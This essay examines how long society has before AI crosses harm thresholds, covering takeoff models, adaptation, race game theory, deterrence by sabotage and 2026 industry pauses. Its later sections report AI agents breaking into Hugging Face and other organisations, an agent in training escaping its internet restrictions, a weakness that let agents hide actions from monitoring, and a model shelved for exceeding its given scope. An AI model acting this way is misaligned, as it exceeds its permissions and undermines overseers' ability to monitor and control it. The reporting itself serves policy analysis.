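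None of these histories is a good guide to general systems. A better chess program was no better at anything else, and little money depended on it. Today's developers spend many billions of dollars on models that improve at hundreds of tasks at once, which is a reason to expect these models to cross the window faster. They could also cross it more slowly, because training data for institutional work is harder to produce. A program can learn a game by playing itself millions of times, since the rules are fixed and the winner is clear, but a benefits office can't generate millions of realistic claims with known right answers.

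The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that many real tasks resemble chess, where fast calculation is a decisive advantage. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) repeats their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count somewhat against the second prediction, because AI out-argued elite debaters and raised three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. However, participants gave away only part of a £1 bonus, so donating was barely against their interests.

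### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson estimated the crossing time for general AI in a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The starting point is well above the floor for many office jobs. Davidson thinks AI at the end point could very likely take power from humanity permanently if it wanted to, so most ceilings lie before that point.

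The model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. (Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are.) Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed depends on three quantities:

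effective compute = quality of methods × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the quantities multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. Davidson first supposed that AI does nothing to speed up its own development. Effective compute would then grow about 5-fold a year initially, slowing to about 2.5-fold once developers could no longer raise spending by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. At an average of roughly 3-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 8 years.

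He then replaced this simple division with a simulation of the economy. Adding more realistic limits on human research and investment lengthened the crossing to about 12 years. Letting AI take over part of the research, and letting the extra output pay for larger training runs, cut it to about 5. When he ran the simulation many times with different inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median was about 3 years.

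| Version of the model | Increase in effective compute | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple division | 10,000-fold | 8 years |
| Simulation, without help from AI | 10,000-fold | 12 years |
| Simulation, with help from AI | 10,000-fold | 5 years |
| Median of many runs | about 2,000-fold | 3 years |

The increase in the last row is smaller because some runs assume that AI able to do every task is fairly easy to train, so the gap cannot be large. A tenth of the runs finished within 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5 years, so the model is compatible with almost any estimate of the crossing time except several decades.

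A published criticism found that the model's code can lower the estimated computation needed to automate the easiest tasks when the estimate for the hardest tasks rises. Evidence about the hardest tasks is no reason to think that the easiest ones are easier. The result arises because the code calculates the requirement for the easiest tasks from the gap between the requirements for 20% of tasks and for all tasks. If the estimate for all tasks rises a thousandfold while the estimate for 20% stays the same, the estimate for 5% falls to about a twelfth of what it was. The surge of investment that follows early automation then arrives about two and a half years sooner.

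This flaw shows that the 3-year estimate depends on an assumed curve between easy and hard tasks, for which there is little evidence. The estimate could be too long or too short. The model also doesn't treat training data as a separate input. If AI automated the easy fifth of office work and developers then ran out of good examples of the rest, the crossing could take much longer even with plenty of computation.

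### The measured pace

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks to place models on one scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year.

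Progress on the index sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Davidson's model predicts that progress will keep accelerating as AI does more of the research, but the index does not show this yet. This is only weak evidence against a very short crossing, because the acceleration may not begin until AI can do most research tasks without help.

Chess programs took decades to go from hopeless to excellent, but AI systems can make similar progress on a single benchmark in months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods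 for managing the model's memory of earlier steps.

But the foundation chose these puzzles because models were bad at them, which gave developers an obvious target. On the Remote Labor Index, the test that most resembles a job because it uses whole freelance projects, the best agent's score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. This progress is also rapid, but it is slower than on the puzzles and leaves most of the work undone. An AI system could therefore cross the ceiling for some narrow harm while still falling short of the floor for a demanding job.

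### Raising the ceiling

Society can also raise the level of capability at which AI becomes disruptive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Limits on AI systems act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three.

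Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that appear to come from a manager in the benefits office, hoping an officer will reply with claimants' bank details. The ministry could make this harder by not publishing its officers' names and addresses, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It could train officers to recognise such emails and require two people to approve any release of records, which is defence. If the details leak anyway, it could warn the banks and issue emergency payments to anyone whose account has been emptied, which is remedy. These measures don't change the criminal's model, but the criminal would need a better one to do the same damage.

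Adaptation has an advantage over limits on the model, such as removing biological knowledge, because those limits tend to block good uses along with bad ones. An adaptation such as requiring two officers to approve a release of records only slows the office down. Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to road safety in Britain, where collisions with pedestrians rose and later fell. People became more careful around cars, but governments also had to set speed limits and run safety campaigns.

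For job losses, where the ceiling is barely above the floor, remedy may be the only way to create a window. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn. This is possible even with so-so automation. In the earlier example, where machines were only 5% cheaper than workers, wages fell by about $58 billion while total output rose by $3 billion. The machines' owners could therefore repay the workers' whole loss and still be $3 billion better off. Whether a government would make them do so is a political question that limits on AI ability can't settle.

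The time society has to adapt depends on how quickly a dangerous AI ability spreads. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models that can do it are widely available. Toner accepts that such abilities could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, but thinks that keeping them out of those hands indefinitely would fail because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

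Governments can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying wide release of a new ability by a year or two, or by learning to forecast it earlier. If forecasters see an ability coming six months before the first model has it, and wide release follows four months after that, defenders have ten months. That is enough time to stockpile masks or change the rules for approving payments, but probably not to replace a ministry's old payment software.

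Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is less confident that adaptation would work against AI that acts on its own, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

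### When weaker actors catch up

The ceiling on what society can tolerate falls as an ability spreads. Suppose ten organisations have a model that could disable a payment system, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one will misuse it that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If 10,000 organisations have the model, the chance is more than 99.99%. An ability that society could tolerate when only a few careful organisations had it therefore becomes disruptive without any improvement in the model. More users also make more attempts, so a model that rarely succeeds can still do serious damage.

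AI abilities spread partly because training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computation. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A rival can catch up even with a small share of the leader's computation, as the calculations about a training cap showed. Abilities also spread when developers lose control of models they have already trained. Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to selected researchers.

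Open-weight models make the delay easier to measure, because anyone can download them. In May 2026 Epoch AI put their lag behind the best closed models at about four months. At the index's recent pace, that is about 5 points. The lag is an average across many abilities, and a particular dangerous skill may take longer to appear in open models if it needs specialised training that their developers haven't done.

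Not everyone who can download a model can run it. A large open-weight model may need a group of expensive server chips, which a foreign intelligence agency can easily afford but a teenager can't. Toner estimates that an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A ministry may therefore have a few months to prepare for misuse by hostile states and two years to prepare for misuse by amateurs.

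### Slow institutions and fast attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is more time than the pace of AI research suggests. They treat AI as a "normal technology", meaning one that, like electricity, is powerful but slow to change society. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Better models speed up the first stage but do little for the last, which depends on retraining people, rewriting contracts and settling who is liable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI has its effects when people use it, each stage gives society a chance to influence the outcome.

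As evidence, they point out that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Everyone could get the new tools at once, but few people changed their work habits.

American surveys show that generative AI has spread quickly but is used for a small share of work. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in late 2024, and that it had spread faster than personal computers or the internet did after their first mass-market products. But 10% of employed people used it every working day, and it assisted with 1% to 7% of all working hours. Firms have been slower to adopt it. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to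 Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that rate, it would take almost five more years for half of all firms to use AI, and many of those would use it for only a few tasks.

Slow adoption makes a sudden collapse in employment less likely, and it gives governments time to deal with harms from institutions' own use of AI, such as the loss of experienced officers. Davidson's model doesn't contradict this, because it measures what AI *could* readily automate and ignores delays in putting it to work.

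An attacker doesn't have to wait for procurement or staff training, and can accept a tool that fails nine times in ten. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and on how well society can absorb an attack. They note that security tools free to download for years can find certain faults far faster than any person, and have helped defenders greatly. They also admit that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that teenagers took down major websites before defences improved.

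They oppose heavy restrictions on AI companies for much the same reason as Toner, which is that open-weight models are only months behind. They would rather spend on defence for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public offices. But they describe the American government as poor at work that needs many agencies to cooperate, which is a serious problem for their proposal. The slow adoption that protects workers also delays defence. A hospital that takes five years to install an AI clerk may take as long to replace outdated software that an attacker with AI can exploit today.

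### A worked example

The time left before AI reaches a given ceiling can be written as

*T* = (*C* − *A*) / (*g* − *a*)

where *C* is the ceiling, *A* is the current ability of AI, *g* is how much that ability grows each year, and *a* is how much the ceiling rises each year. The following numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has located the ceiling for any harm on the Epoch Capabilities Index or a similar scale. Suppose that AI is 15 points below the ceiling for breaking into the ministry's payment system and gains 15 points a year. If the ministry does nothing, AI reaches the ceiling in a year. If better security raises the ceiling by 5 points a year, the gap closes by only 10 points a year and lasts 18 months.

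| Growth in AI ability | Fixed ceiling | Ceiling rises 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 1 year | 18 months |
| 7.5 points a year | 2 years | 6 years |

Adaptation helps much more when AI improves more slowly. Halving the pace of AI doubles the time left before it reaches the ceiling if the ceiling is fixed, but quadruples it if the ministry keeps improving its security. If the ceiling rose as fast as AI improved, AI would never reach it. Slowing AI down and adapting to it therefore make each other more effective, though their supporters often present them as alternatives.

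The answer also depends on which models an attacker can use. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, or 5 points at this pace. An attacker limited to them starts 20 points below the ceiling instead of 15, so the ministry has 16 months without adaptation and two years with it.

In practice, both AI capability and society's defences can improve in sudden steps. A new model may raise AI's score by several points on the day of its release, or be far better at hacking than its overall score would indicate. A rule that the bank must phone an officer before making a large payment might raise the ceiling for theft by 5 points in a week. If AI gains 15 points a year, it would take four more months to reach the new ceiling.

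AI is already above the ceiling for some harms, such as flooding a public consultation with plausible comments. In these cases, gradual adaptation would reopen the window only if the ceiling rose faster than AI improved, and it would have to keep doing so for years if the gap were large. A ministry would do better to look for a single change that lifts the ceiling back above current models, such as accepting comments only from people who have proved who they are.

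## Whether competitors would respect a ceiling

If AI advances at half the pace, a ministry has much more time to improve its security, but no developer can slow AI down alone. If one company stops at an agreed level and another carries on, the stronger model will exist anyway, and the company that stopped will lose customers to its competitor. Firms or states could therefore all exceed a ceiling even if they all want one.

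### A race between two countries

Carlsmith describes a simple race between two countries to build superintelligence. The leaders of one country believe that if they build it and their rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and that they will lead the world if humanity survives. If the rival builds it first, they put the risk at 60%, and the rival will lead the world if humanity survives. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10% and the two share influence.

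Carlsmith's example has no values for these worlds, but adding some shows what the choice depends on. Let extinction be worth 0 to the leaders, a world they lead 1, and a shared world *s*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*s*. Holding back is the better reply when

0.9*s* > 0.5

which means that *s* must be above about 0.56. Suppose a shared world is worth the average of a world they lead and a world the rival leads. The condition then holds if the rival's world is worth more than 0.11, so the leaders only have to think that living under their rival would be somewhat better than extinction.

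If the rival rushes, the leaders do better by rushing too. Suppose the leaders value a world led by the rival at 0.2, and each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush. The leaders' choices are then worth the following amounts.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, with a shared world worth 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Hold back, with a shared world worth 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
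| Rush | 0.50 | 0.29 |

With a shared world worth 0.5, rushing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival's leaders have the same values, both countries rush and each gets 0.29, although mutual restraint would give each 0.45. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by rushing.

When a shared world is worth 0.7, the race is a stag hunt. The game is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, though either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers to stay if he expects the other to stay, and to leave otherwise. Similarly, two countries will both hold back if they expect restraint from each other, and will race if they expect a race.

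Even in a stag hunt, holding back takes a good deal of trust. If a shared world is worth 0.7, the leaders should hold back only if they think the rival is more than 62% likely to do the same. If it is worth 0.9, the threshold falls to 40%. With five independent rivals, any one of whom could spoil the result by rushing, the leaders would have to be about 91% sure of each if a shared world is worth 0.7. Inspections of chips and data centres are valuable partly because they can raise this confidence.

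Carlsmith argues that people shouldn't assume real AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that treats its rival's defection as certain will defect too and so bring about the defection it expected. He doesn't claim that it is a stag hunt either. If two hurried projects are far more dangerous than one, holding back can be the best reply to a rival who rushes. In this example, though, the risk with both rushing would have to exceed about 87%.

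He also describes a worse case than either game, in which one side doesn't believe in the danger. Its leaders might put the risk at 5% if they rush alone and 1% if nobody rushes. They would then hold back only if they valued a shared world at least 96% as much as one they led. They might also refuse an agreement that bound everyone, because they would see little to gain from it.

### When others bear most of the cost

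Restraint is probably harder to achieve for economic disruption than for extinction. A company that causes human extinction also destroys itself, but one that disrupts the job market may bear very little of the damage. If going above the ceiling earns a firm *g* and costs society *c*, of which the firm bears a share *b*, the firm gains whenever

*g* > *bc*

Suppose that 100 firms could each earn $50 million by replacing their AI systems with ones above the ceiling. Each firm that does so causes $1 billion of damage, which falls equally on all 100. It bears $10 million of that damage and comes out $40 million ahead. If all of them do it, each earns $50 million and bears $1 billion of damage. They would all be much better off under a ceiling, but any one of them would gain $40 million by breaking it, whatever the others did.

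Real firms often bear even less of the damage. When pricing programs learn to collude, customers pay more and the firms profit. At the other extreme, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through its own faulty program, and the risk of such a loss gives any trading firm a selfish reason to limit its software.

A law can change the calculation by making firms pay for more of the harm, through taxes or liability. In the illustration, a firm would have to bear more than 5% of the damage for the ceiling to be worth keeping. When most of the harm stays within one country, its government can impose such a law without waiting for a treaty. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint because one ordinary function of a state is to get private companies to solve problems they can't solve separately. A government may still hesitate if it expects its firms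 to lose customers to foreign firms that face no such law.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how competition affects the care that developers take. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

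The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it was going to win with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. More teams and more enmity both increase it. A larger μ reduces it, because a team then gains less by cutting corners than it would from being more able.

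Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest. For this case, their formulas give these risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
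| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race in the model more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to drop precautions than a team that knows nothing about its rivals. AI companies publish benchmark scores whenever they release a system, so the real race is nearer to the right-hand column. However, teams in the model learn only how capable their rivals are. The model leaves out inspectors who could report whether a rival is keeping to a limit. The paper also notes that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

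The numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model has one winner, one moment of danger and no way to make a binding agreement. It also assumes that safety always costs speed, which is false for a ministry that won't buy an AI clerk until the supplier can show that it is reliable. But the model shows how much the number of competitors matters. With an enmity of 0.5 and no information, two teams take every precaution, while five teams face a 60% risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would make the race safer but leave fewer people in control of the result.

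### The claim that nobody can hold back the technology

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, think a ceiling can only delay more capable systems. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that societies discover technologies in an order fixed by physics and economics. Part of their evidence is that separate inventors often reach the same result at almost the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On this view, if one developer declines to build a system, another will soon build it.

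They accept that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas. They expect restraint to fail when a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, and they think AI that replaces workers will give one. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, while a tool that helps cleaners still needs a cleaner in every room. This resembles Gwern's argument that tools lose to agents because the human using the tool remains a bottleneck.

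The argument is stronger about whether a technology arrives than about when. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay or regulation may be possible, and a delay would be valuable for the capability window because ten more years would let a ministry replace its old payment software. Their example of GPT-4 also suggests that governments have some control over timing. They infer that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. If models appear soon after the chips do, whoever controls the supply of chips can influence when the next models appear.

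The essay also argues that full automation is desirable and that people should speed it up, and it ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. The belief that restraint is hopeless is convenient for a company that sells automation, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. In a stag hunt, the belief also makes restraint less likely if enough competitors share it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

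States might keep each other below a ceiling by threatening to wreck any project that exceeds it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence is in danger whether or not the rival can control it, and so has a strong motive to act first. The state could begin with spying, then secretly sabotage the model's training, launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally use missiles.

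Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation between great powers, because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies or hackers could still get in. They have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and without verification each side would assume the other was working in secret.

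In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-country example, rushing alone is worth 0.50 to a country's leaders and mutual restraint is worth 0.45. If the rival disables their project and nothing else changes, the leaders are back at 0.45, so they lose nothing by trying. To deter them, sabotage has to leave them worse off than restraint would, for example by wasting the money spent on the project or by starting a wider conflict. If that further loss is 0.1 on the same scale, the threat deters them when the chance of successful sabotage is above one in three. Sabotage could still stop a project that the threat had failed to deter.

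Carlsmith finds such a regime "dangerously unstable" at first glance, because it fails if a country learns to defend its projects. But he sees an advantage in how little agreement it needs between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make it safer by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

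Even if sabotage works, it enforces only a very high ceiling. No government is likely to attack a foreign data centre because a pricing program colludes or a model writes fake comments to a regulator. The strategy also encourages stronger AI below that ceiling, since Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to adopt AI weapons and use AI widely in their economies. It might prevent one state from dominating the rest, but it would not protect a benefits office from attackers who use models that great powers already tolerate.

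### The cost of waiting

Some people would oppose a ceiling even if everyone else respected it, because holding AI back has a cost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a safe superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with such medicine they would have about 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

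(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile, but usually only a few years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very quickly and pointless if it progresses very slowly. Under many assumptions, he favours developing a deployable system quickly, then pausing briefly before launch. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

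Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal timing for superintelligence* a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom replied, in the comments on a forum copy of the paper, that the analysis covers only the ordinary interests of people who already exist, and that he wouldn't defend this as the correct or complete view. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives them much weight will accept a longer delay.

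Carlsmith disputes the death rate implied by Bostrom's calculation, even for people alive today. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years of life implies that 2.5% of them die each year, but the actual rate is about 0.75%, or 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. Both figures can be right, because most people have a low risk of death now and a high one in old age, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a delay of only a few years. If the risk from superintelligence is 20%, a year's delay has to reduce it by about 2 percentage points on Bostrom's figure to outweigh the deaths it allows, and by only 0.6 on Carlsmith's.

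Bounded AI would reduce the harm of waiting. If systems inside the capability window can find new drugs, fewer people die while the ceiling holds, and a longer delay becomes reasonable. Carlsmith makes this point about tools that fall short of superintelligence, though he suspects that giving up the stronger systems will mean a greater sacrifice than supporters of such tools hope. Someone with a fatal illness also has much more to gain from speed than a healthy twenty-year-old, so people who agree completely about the risks may still disagree about the ceiling.

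### Who enforces it

Carlsmith's most serious worry about restraint is that enforcing it could concentrate power. Within one country, enforcement needn't have this effect. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could likewise own no models and still decide which ones are safe enough to build.

Nobody is neutral enough to enforce a ceiling between rival states. Suppose an American company wants permission to train a stronger model and has to explain its methods to an international body. If some of the body's staff secretly work for China, those methods could soon reach a hidden Chinese project, which would need less computing power to catch up. The states could avoid this by sharing everything and merging their projects, or one of them could become strong enough to impose the rules on the rest. Either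 way, a very small group would control the most advanced AI.

A single approved project would recreate a danger that a ceiling is partly meant to prevent, because it would give a few people exclusive access to the strongest models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned about such access. Carlsmith mentions precautions such as spreading oversight over several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states that cheat, but he notes that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power in whichever company or country wins.

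A permanent ceiling is in one respect easier to enforce than a series of approvals: developers don't have to show why their next model would be safe, so inspectors need to learn fewer secrets. But Carlsmith thinks states are less likely to adopt a ban that can never be lifted.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new version no longer requires a pause if Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In Carlsmith's terms, the company is still prepared to "burn a lead", or use an advantage over rivals to spend more time on safety, but it won't promise to drop out of the race. One would expect this from a developer that thinks its rivals will rush,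 and it makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest.

OpenAI "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to a company statement quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote in August that it had stopped running its most advanced models on some kinds of research task immediately after the incident, and that meeting higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to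 its post *Path to Astra*.

Another pause followed in September, when an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It then blocked internet access, set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

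Anthropic also paused some of its work. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside security tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its own models broke into three organisations during tests.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that companies never give up speed for safety. But both companies had unusually strong reasons to pause. Their systems had attacked real organisations, and by early September a senator was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In terms of the earlier example, OpenAI had come to bear a large share of the damage. A company whose AI clerks put thousands of officers out of work suffers no comparable harm itself, and no developer is known to have paused in 2026 because of job losses.

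### Stopping at a level

A pause after an incident ends when the company has repaired the fault, and the next model can be stronger than the last. To keep to a ceiling, a company would have to leave a stronger model unbuilt, or at least unused, even when nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI's pauses mainly strengthened the limits on permission, rather than those on ability or disposition, by cutting off its agents' internet access without reducing their skills.

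OpenAI's restraint can be tested against a threshold it had already written. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities, includes a "Critical" level for skill in attacking software. On 1 September the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began to release Astra with safeguards that block advanced security requests. Reaching the threshold changed who could use the skill and how, but it didn't stop OpenAI from developing that skill further, and in November the company released the more specialised GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. A developer that writes its own limits can also change them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which may well improve it.

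OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a real stop. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within the scope it was given in internal tests. OpenAI held back a product it had already built while its competitors were releasing theirs. However, the problem was the model's disposition, so the decision would not prevent OpenAI from releasing an equally capable model that it had trained to stay within its instructions.

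Some industry leaders have asked for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators, that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, however, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

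The commitment that Anthropic and OpenAI made is the one that slows them down least. Evaluators can work inside a company that is moving as fast as ever, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Amodei may still have been sincere, because in a stag hunt a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Evaluators might also help competitors trust one another later by reporting whether companies keep their promises. But an agreement on pace would have to include every company that could take the lead, and Zuckerberg's response suggests that at least one isn't persuaded. It would probably also need government approval, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

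The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is not legally enforceable, and none of those measures limits how capable a model may be. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month, which is consistent with accepting limits only if its rivals must accept them too.

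The United States and China have also agreed to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the new dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance it. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent said that they would keep competing, and he announced no limit on what either side may build.

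An alert channel is still useful in a stag hunt, because it makes each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and officials who already talk to each other can agree on inspections sooner. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises Ord's view that an agreement not to build superintelligence is more plausible than people assume. If progress is gradual, people will be able to see the danger in existing systems, whereas today's doubts assume it will stay abstract. The events of 2026 give this some support, since actual break-ins led to pauses, but each time OpenAI was training its most advanced models again within weeks.

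Customers can more easily choose to stay at a fixed capability level than developers can. A benefits office doesn't compete with other benefits offices for claimants, so it loses no business if it keeps a weaker AI clerk than it could afford. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier could retire the clerk. Keeping a weaker clerk would limit the risk from the clerk's errors and the temptation to give it more authority, but it wouldn't affect which models are available to people trying to break into the payment system.

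## Earlier technologies held at limited strength

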